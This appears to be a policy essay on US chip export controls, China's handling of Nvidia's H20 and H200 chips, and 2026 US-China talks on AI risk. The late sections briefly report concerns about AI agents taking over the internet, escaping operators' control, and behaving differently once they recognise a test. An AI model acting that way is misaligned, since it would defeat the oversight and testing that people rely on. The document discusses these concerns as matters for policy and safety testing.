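Government spending on chip factories is harder to fake than optimism, but it doesn't show whether leaders are confident. A government may pay for factories because it expects domestic chips to succeed or because it fears losing its foreign supplies. Heavy spending mainly rules out the extremes, because leaders who thought the problem solved could have slowed down, and leaders who thought it hopeless would have had little reason to continue. In late 2025, ten months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, there was no sign of a pause. Duchâtel and Šebok (2025), in *Semiconductors*, described Chinese policy as an industrial "steamroller in motion".

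CSIS found that state-backed investment rose after each tightening of the controls. This fits worry somewhat better than confidence, because leaders who believed that tighter controls were already helping China would have had less need to add money each time. But officials may also have used each new US rule to win approval for projects they already wanted.

Chinese import policy suggests a similar concern. CSIS reports that state support from 2014 had done little to increase the use of Chinese chipmaking equipment by 2021, because customers did not want it. Chinese suppliers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the United States and its allies tightened their controls. Their share rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. Customers had been slow to switch when they had a choice, so officials had reason to fear that renewed Nvidia sales would bring back the old dependence.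 Beijing was reportedly planning to limit how many advanced AI chips Chinese companies could import. Such a limit makes sense if leaders expect domestic chips to become good enough eventually but doubt that companies would choose them now.

Chinese officials may feel more secure about AI models. Asia Society noted public reports in 2026 that Beijing was considering restrictions on exports of advanced Chinese models, although laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop publishing theirs. Beijing would be unlikely to consider such restrictions unless it thought the models were valuable.

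## What the story changed in bargaining over chips and trade

If China's leaders believed that the chip controls had failed, they should have been unwilling to give up much to have them lifted. If they believed that the controls had helped China, they should not have asked for looser ones at all. Since 2025 Washington has twice offered to sell China chips it had been withholding, and the two sides have negotiated many times, so these predictions can be compared with what Beijing did.

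A single refusal is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks of the controls. A government can turn down a chip for other reasons, and it can ask for things it hardly wants in order to trade them away later. A pattern across several negotiations is better evidence, especially where Beijing's choices hurt Chinese companies.

### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. The chip's fast memory made it useful for inference despite its limited processing power. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which amounted to a ban, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington had made H20 sales part of a deal to restore supplies of Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also said on television that the aim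 was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones.

Beijing did not welcome the offer. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", hidden features that could let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia said the chip had none. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state television, called the H20 neither safe nor advanced and said Chinese customers could choose not to buy it. Officials discouraged companies from ordering it, particularly for government work. In September regulators reportedly told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

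China's refusal of the H20 could suggest that it thought the controls had failed, but the H20 was a weak chip by then, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would have by refusing a good one. The security complaint also had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed making exporters build location tracking into advanced chips. According to the *Financial Times*, senior Chinese officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting, which helped turn regulators against the H20. Their resentment at being called future addicts reflects a worry about dependence, which they could have without much faith in domestic chips.

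The *Financial Times* also reported in August that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Beijing was therefore discouraging purchases of one American product while asking for easier access to the memory Chinese companies needed to make their own AI chips.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October China's Ministry of Commerce announced much wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The ministry would decide case by case on rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. The US had used nearly the same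 chip threshold in October 2022, and it too had claimed jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later, on 30 October, he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. It suspended both the Affiliates Rule and the 9 October controls for a year, as ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes. Washington also lowered some tariffs, and China promised to buy American soybeans. According to the White House, China also agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies, including an antitrust case against Nvidia.

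At Busan, Beijing made concessions to have a US export control lifted, but mostly on a three-week-old measure whose main provisions had not yet taken effect. It kept the rare-earth licensing system it had introduced in April 2025. The main US chip controls of 2022 to 2024 also stayed in force, and nothing in the published terms suggests that Beijing offered anything to have them lifted. This fits the prediction that China would concede little, although Washington may have refused to negotiate over those controls.

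### The H200 and the chips in Hong Kong

The next chip on offer, the H200, was much better. It belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and Chinese chips have not matched it for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trump said after the Busan meeting that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that Washington began reviewing export applications one by one in January 2026. Under the arrangement, the US government collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

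The US government approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips for each buyer, or about 750,000 in all. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at up to 100,000 each. By either figure, the US government had licensed far more chips than China let in.

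Chinese customs stopped the deliveries. In July a US trade official said that very few H200s had reached China and Hong Kong, Stan reports. The same month the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told several companies they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. James adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

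Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export rules but has its own customs, so a chip can arrive there with Washington's permission and still need Beijing's to enter the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in the city, according to two people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

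The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had covered all 600,000 stockpiled chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little. At a plausible price of $30,000 each, they would cover about 80,000 chips. The anonymous estimate may be too high, or many of the chips may have reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia did not count in this total. But the sources agree that Beijing let in only a small share of the chips Washington had licensed.

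This caution made advanced chips more expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that US rules allow. The cards' combined list price was more than $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. Beijing may not let the cards in, but the orders are good evidence of what the companies would buy if they could.

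The government's rules suggest a view somewhere between the backfire story and its opposite. Officials allowed some H200s for training but steered inference to domestic processors, which implies they considered Chinese chips good enough for inference but not yet for training. Engineers have said something similar in public. If leaders had been convinced that the controls no longer mattered, they would not have needed the exception for training.

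On 17 November Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### What Xi asked for at the 2026 summits

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to describe their relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability" and to set up a Board of Trade. The US trade representative said afterwards that they had not discussed chip export controls. This is only weak evidence that Beijing no longer cared much about the controls. Critics in Congress object to any bargaining over security controls, so a US official had good reason to say there had been none. The United States had also already granted the H200 licences, and China was by then holding up deliveries.

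By September, when Xi visited Washington, he was reportedly seeking looser controls again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, a *Fortune* article, calls this one of Xi's "top asks". Roytburg names no source, but the claim is consistent with what observers in the region saw. Kok and Lim (2026), in *Why the Trump-Xi summit in Washington could be considered a win*, describe the controls as a sore point for Beijing and note that Washington held out no prospect of easing them.

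China also got less time than it wanted. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, and Beijing had reportedly sought to extend it to the end of Trump's term in 2029. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced an extension only to 10 January 2027. He said the two sides had discussed whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (ChinaTechNews, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the extension. The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and announced a deal on US coal exports to China.

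Beijing seems to have offered very little for looser chip controls, and what it offered is the best available measure of how much it valued looser controls. It was meeting its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, according to ChinaTechNews's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Huang Chin-Hao, a political scientist in Singapore, told Kok and Lim that Washington would probably want better access to rare earths before it lowered trade barriers or made the truce more permanent.

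Beijing may have made a low bid on chips because it thought the controls had failed, or because it thought rare earths were too valuable to give away. Xi also had other uses for any concession. He pressed Trump on Taiwan at every summit, and by September the US administration had delayed announcing a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island. If Beijing was saving its best offers for Taiwan, its low bid on chips is weak evidence of how much the controls hurt.

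Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, described a more general tactic to Reuters in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). He said the Chinese had "learned their lesson" and would now fulfil promises step by step instead of all at once. Holding something back gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher, as it did two months after Xi's visit.

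### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could get around both governments' limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to stop this with a rule that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), would prevent buyers from using remote computing to avoid the existing restrictions. In an unusual admission, the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent is also one of the main negotiators with China.

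The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying US-owned customers, because officials thought buyers there might pass them on to China.

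Beijing protested the next day. The Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of departing from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if it persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries and undermining its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

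Neither ministry was reported as saying that the rule would fail or would make China stronger. That argument would be self-defeating in diplomacy, because a government that says a measure helps it has no grounds to demand its removal. The two messages can still appear side by side. In June, Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) printed the Ministry of Commerce's complaint to Washington about harm to Chinese companies above a link to a commentary for the paper's readers, "Higher walls, stronger innovation".

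Xi kept the dispute from disrupting the third summit of the year, in Shenzhen. On 9 November, a week before the rule, China had said it would keep certain trade measures suspended, which effectively extended the truce on its side, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). On 18 November Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, as Ng notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The rule took effect the next day, while they were meeting. China's official account of the talks mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths.

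Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thought Xi was courting Trump because "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). In her view, Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the US administration and saw Trump as its best hope of preventing more. If she is right, Xi was working hard to avoid controls that, according to the backfire story, are good for China.

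More controls seemed likely. Tao reports that on 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. By then Beijing had threatened countermeasures but, according to Tao, had taken no action beyond protest. Negotiators were expected to leave a further extension of the truce to a meeting of the two presidents in Miami in December.

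### Why Beijing refuses chips and asks for looser controls

Demanding looser US controls while keeping out chips that Washington is willing to sell would be contradictory only if Beijing wanted all American technology equally. Chinese customs can block any chip that officials consider harmful to domestic industry, whatever the US rules are, but it cannot supply a lithography machine that a foreign government refuses to license. Looser US controls would therefore let Beijing buy what China cannot make and block what competes with Huawei.

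This also weakens one inference people draw from the backfire story. Lu Feng argued that Chinese chipmakers improve when customers have no foreign alternative. A leader could fully accept this and still want the US to lift its controls, because Chinese import limits would protect the same chipmakers without cutting off their access to equipment.

There is fairly direct evidence that Beijing is protecting its chipmakers' market. Reuters reported in November 2025, just after the truce, that the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The terms for the H200 also protect Chinese suppliers by reserving inference for them, the area where their chips are most competitive. The protest against the remote-access rule fits this motive too, because if companies train their models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Huawei keeps the home market and Chinese AI laboratories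 still get the computing power they need. The new rule threatens that compromise. If it holds and protection is the main motive, officials will have to choose between letting in more H200s and accepting slower progress in AI models.

A Chinese preference for chipmaking tools and memory over finished chips would explain both halves of the puzzle. A shipment of finished chips adds computing power once and takes orders away from Huawei. Better tools would let SMIC make more chips for years, and high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese officials reportedly asked for in August 2025, would relieve Huawei's other main shortage. But none of the reports on the 2026 summits specifies which controls Xi wanted to loosen, so it is only an informed guess that he meant those on tools and memory. Washington kept offering finished chips, which were what Nvidia wanted to sell.

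Some of the refusals may have been a bargaining tactic, since a buyer who seems uninterested can get a better offer. This appeared to work in 2025, when Beijing rejected the H20 in August and Trump was offering the H200 by December. China's antitrust case against Nvidia may have served a similar purpose. The market regulator opened it in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding against the company during trade talks in September 2025. By the White House's account of the Busan deal, China then agreed to end the case. But bargaining doesn't explain well why Beijing also held back purchases of the H200 for most of 2026, while prices tripled and companies resorted to intermediaries. A government that was bluffing would probably have accepted the H200, particularly as Washington showed no sign of offering anything newer.

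Chinese agencies may also disagree with one another, or they may be doing different jobs under a single policy. The internet regulator questioned Nvidia, customs stopped the shipments and the Ministry of Commerce demanded looser controls, while the industry ministry and the state planning agency have their own interest in domestic suppliers. No case has come to light of one agency approving imports that another then blocked, which would be evidence of a real split. The policy has also been fairly steady since the summer of 2025, with more exceptions over time but no reversal. Divisions are easier to see on the American side, where the same administration licensed hundreds of thousands of H200s and then restricted the rental of similar chips abroad.

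The best-supported explanation is therefore that China is protecting its domestic market, and a preference for machines and memory is the most natural addition to it. Chinese leaders could have both motives without believing that the controls have failed. They need only expect domestic chips to become good enough if Chinese companies are made to buy them.

### Rare earths as the source of leverage

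If Chinese breakthroughs had strengthened Beijing's hand, Washington should have retreated after them. It mostly did the opposite. Seven weeks after Huawei launched the Mate 60, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, and less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20. (The department had been working on the 2023 update before the phone appeared, so the timing there is partly a coincidence.)

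Washington's retreats followed pressure on rare earths. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made from them, in response to new US tariffs. Shortages soon disrupted foreign car factories. In May, the United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in early July, after talks in London about restoring rare-earth supplies, and Lutnick tied the renewed sale of H20 chips to the same bargain. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule came three weeks after China's October rare-earth controls.

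This sequence is better evidence than any speech about Huawei, because US officials themselves described some of the concessions as part of an exchange. It also explains Beijing's behaviour since the truce. Rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, AsiaOne reports, so Beijing can still use them to apply pressure. But Washington had concerns besides rare earths. Trump wanted farm purchases and successful summits, and American companies were lobbying for access to China.

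China's leverage over rare earths had deterred Washington from some measures, but not from the remote-access rule. Washington issued the rule although China could still restrict rare earths further and was about to host Trump. Beijing may have decided that a new trade war would hurt China more than the rule would, or it may have been waiting for Miami.

Confidence in domestic technology could still have mattered indirectly. Cutting off rare earths risks US retaliation against China's chip industry, as happened in May 2025, and China's leaders are more likely to take that risk if they think the industry can survive. This is probably the most plausible way the story could have affected Beijing's bargaining. But there is no public record of Xi or his negotiators reasoning this way, and China's dominance in rare earths would have given them leverage even if DeepSeek had failed.

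| Event | Belief that the controls had failed | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Leverage from rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington allows the H20 again, July 2025 | Does not explain it | Does not explain it | Explains it well |
| Both sides suspend new controls at Busan | Explains only China's low price | Does not explain it | Explains it well |
| Beijing discourages the H20 and holds back the H200 | Explains it partly, but not the exception for training | Explains it well | Does not explain it |
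| Xi reportedly asks for looser controls, September 2026 | Counts against it | Explains it if he wanted machines and memory | Explains why he thought he could ask |
| Beijing offers little in return | Explains it | Explains it if Washington offered only finished chips | Explains it |
| Beijing protests against the remote-access rule | Counts against it | Explains it if companies were meant to train abroad | Does not explain it |

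In the licensing of the H200, Chinese breakthroughs may have influenced Washington more than they influenced Beijing. Trump's decision to license the chip followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, who argued that the controls were helping Huawei. Bloomberg reported at the time that White House officials also considered Huawei's ability to offer systems with comparable performance. If so, Huawei's progress helped win a concession by persuading Americans that withholding the chip was less useful, although Beijing then turned most of the chips away.

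## Whether Beijing came to see less need for AI risk agreements

In bargaining over chips and rare earths, each government mostly wanted things the other would rather have kept, but both can gain from an agreement to reduce a shared risk, such as a channel for warning each other about AI accidents. A government may still refuse such an agreement if it thinks it is about to win the AI race, or if it suspects the other side of using safety as an excuse to hold it back. Chinese commentators had been saying since 2023 that Washington was trying to hold China back and failing, which could have encouraged either belief.

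### Three readings and what they predict

Confidence could have made Beijing less interested in agreements on AI risk. A country that expects to overtake its rival loses more from a shared slowdown than one that expects to fall behind, and it has less reason to want American help with testing its models. If so, Beijing should have been more likely to postpone meetings, send junior officials or leave American proposals unanswered after DeepSeek's success in January 2025.

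Confidence could also have made Beijing more open to agreements. A government that feels weak may avoid negotiating because it expects the stronger side to dictate the terms. If Chinese leaders felt this way before DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Wall Street, the release should have made them more willing to talk and more insistent on equal status.

Alternatively, Beijing's confidence may have mattered much less than its suspicion that the US was trying to contain China. In that case, both before and after DeepSeek, Beijing would have joined talks because they required little of it, used them to complain about chip controls, and rejected any limit on AI that was tied to those controls.

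| Situation | If confidence reduces the need for deals | If confidence lets Beijing talk as an equal | If suspicion of containment matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington proposes talks | Beijing delays | Beijing accepts and stresses equality | Beijing accepts and complains about chips |
| Washington proposes a warning channel | Beijing shows little interest | Beijing agrees | Beijing agrees if chips stay out of it |
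| An American proposes slowing AI while keeping chips from China | Beijing refuses | Beijing refuses or asks for better terms | Beijing refuses |
| China has a technological breakthrough | Beijing becomes less willing | Beijing becomes more willing | Little changes |

Beijing had reason to refuse a plan that combines a slowdown with chip controls however confident it was, so an angry reply to such a plan is weak evidence of its confidence. Its response to talks and warning channels is better evidence, as is any change in its behaviour after DeepSeek.

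### Geneva and Lima, before DeepSeek

In November 2023, about three months after Huawei launched the Mate 60, the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the Geneva meeting the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries and describes its results as modest.

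The two delegations had different expertise. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the mismatch arose because the governments had different aims. China seems to have treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas the US government wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

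Diplomats are also a natural choice for delivering a complaint. In its summary of the meeting, China said its delegation had objected sternly to US restrictions and pressure on Chinese AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. Beijing attended and complained, as one would expect if it was influenced mainly by suspicion of containment.

Six months after the complaint, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi still affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which previews the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement had no means of verification, and it probably required neither side to give up anything it wanted. But it shows that Beijing would accept a restriction on military AI while US chip controls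 were in force, as long as it applied equally to both sides and had nothing to do with chips.

Both events came before DeepSeek's success, so they provide a baseline for judging what Beijing did later. But they came after the Mate 60, when Chinese commentators were already arguing that the controls had failed. Beijing agreed to talks about three months after the phone went on sale, which is weak evidence against the idea that confidence led it to stall.

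### The lapse of 2025 and the summit of May 2026

The Geneva channel then lapsed, which Asia Society attributes to the change of administration in Washington. A person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalled in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the team did not "seem particularly interested". It is hard to tell whether DeepSeek reduced Chinese interest in an agreement, because Beijing had no known American offer on AI risk to accept or refuse in 2025, when DeepSeek should have had its greatest effect on Chinese attitudes.

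Washington changed its mind in the spring of 2026. According to the same report, the debut of Mythos, a powerful new Anthropic model, alarmed both governments, and before Trump's mid-May visit to Beijing officials quietly discussed reviving talks on an emergency channel. A senior US official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in other fields.

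Stan notes that nobody signed anything on AI at the summit, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned competition over technology. But four days after Trump left, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) presented even this general agreement to talk as progress towards a more pragmatic approach.

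Four months passed before officials met, which is slow for a subject that had supposedly alarmed both governments. But no public evidence shows which side, if either, caused the delay.

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and some commentators believed the Trump administration had sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. They pointed in particular to the partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. But Washington had begun exploring talks in May, two months before the conference, and the model that worried it was American.

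### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

On 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi was due at the White House, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow their work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

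Amodei wrote that a worldwide AI slowdown would require China's cooperation and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to chips in foreign data centres. He called for action against Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models.

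From an American point of view, a slowdown agreement and chip controls fit together, because slowing down is less dangerous for a country with a long lead and the controls are meant to lengthen that lead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was that China might not slow down too. For Beijing, the plan meant agreeing to slow down while the controls were also slowing China's progress.

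The essay also came at a bad time, a few days after three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless.

The Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei was fairly restrained. On 14 September Guo said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The Ministry of Commerce was harsher, calling the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. Stan says the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

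A *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said that Amodei's real aim was to curb Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. Even this reply, the angriest, accepted that people might lose control of AI. It argued that leaving China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

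The newspaper also asked three researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, the telecoms commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while he openly sought to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models and so has a commercial interest in restricting them. Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. If Chinese officials think this way, that would help explain why a ministry answered a private essay.

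### How a safety proposal became evidence of weakness

None of these objections depended on believing that the chip controls had failed, since someone who thought they were working very well could still resent a plan to tighten them. The claim that the controls had backfired appeared more clearly on 16 September, when *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported in *Global Times* that Chinese experts saw the call for a slowdown as a sign of American anxiety.

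The argument starts from the claim that Chinese models have nearly caught up despite Washington's efforts to hold China back, for which Qi cites the small gap in Stanford's AI Index. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Anyone who accepts this argument will take a safety warning from an American laboratory as an admission that its lead is slipping, and a more alarming warning as a sign of greater worry about China.

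This turns the proposal upside down. Amodei had presented the danger of advanced AI as a reason for the two countries to cooperate eventually. For a reader who thinks the danger is an excuse, it becomes a reason for China to press on, since slowing down would rescue a rival in trouble. (Qi's experts did not draw that conclusion themselves. They wanted more coordination between the major powers.)

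The experts had a point about the essay, which did set out to preserve an American lead. But they explained the opposite behaviour in the same way. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had just said that the country could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and Qi's article treated this too as evidence of anxiety. It is hard to see what Americans could say that would count against a theory that takes both asking for a slowdown and refusing one as signs of weakness.

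Amodei wanted tighter chip controls because he believed that access to chips still made a difference, which also fits poorly with the claim that the controls had failed. The most advanced AI agents were American, so his fear of what agents might soon do was at least partly a fear of his own industry's products.

This theory probably did not gain much support inside the government. Trade and telecoms experts offered it in a newspaper with a commercial interest in such arguments. Qi ends with Guo's official statement, which criticises American behaviour but does not suggest that the Americans were weak.

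### Lizzi Lee's question

Lizzi C. Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, gave ABC News a version of the Chinese objection that does not depend on either country being weak. If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while restricting the compute such AI needs, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In her view, each country wants to be sure the other cannot cut off a technology it depends on.

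The question is hardest to answer for an agreement to slow AI development. If Chinese laboratories are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated for DeepSeek's V4, and both countries stop developing stronger models for six months, China will still be eight months behind when they resume. American companies will have installed many more chips than Chinese companies in the meantime, so the gap will probably grow. Chinese leaders could consider this a bad deal without believing that the controls backfired, or even that they failed. They would presumably want the US to relax the controls in return, while Amodei wanted to tighten them.

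Other forms of cooperation don't require sharing chips. One government can warn the other about an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control, whichever of them has more compute. The two can also compare ways of testing models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test for loss of control, and on systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He thought such exchanges could improve safety without committing either country to restraint.

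James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at the same event whether arms control was the right model. "The short answer is no," he said, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations require. He preferred to begin with standards and guidelines. These modest ideas partly answer Lee's question but do not address the part about pace.

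China was not alone in its suspicion. In July it had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Countries that worry about access to AI have reasons to agree with Beijing that don't depend on their view of Huawei's chips.

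### What the two governments agreed in September

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of wider trade consultations, which it called candid and constructive.

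Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi then said in public that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) presents this as a sign that Xi, in contrast to Trump, was somewhat open to limits.

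China's official summary of the private talks is more revealing. According to the summary, as quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said that both countries had strong AI capabilities and should "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other". The remark about capabilities is what one would expect from a leader who considers his country an equal, and "not guard against each other" sounds like a polite complaint about export controls, though he did not name them. Xi therefore seems to have been both confident and suspicious, but he still asked for more dialogue.

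According to the summary, Trump also called for stronger cooperation on AI, a warmer statement than anything in his post. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so at first the Chinese version was the only official one.

Late on 25 September the White House announced that the US and China would set up a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet again by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry still called the talks a "China-US AI Dialogue". Earlier that day Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal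 agreement on AI, which was true when they posted it.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that by 26 September both governments had confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications. Beijing had accepted an American proposal within a week, when a government that wanted to stall could easily have asked for more time. But Beijing gave up little. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

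The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the summit that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI together. Despite his earlier remark about blockade and breakthrough, Wang evidently saw no conflict between defying Washington over chips and cooperating with it on AI risk.

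China's Ministry of Commerce described the New York meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg, although their officials had met in Geneva two years before. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) suggests the likely explanation, that these were the first such talks under the Trump administration. They were also the first in which trade officials led China's delegation, a role the Foreign Ministry had in Geneva. The ministry's description is fair only for this new series of talks.

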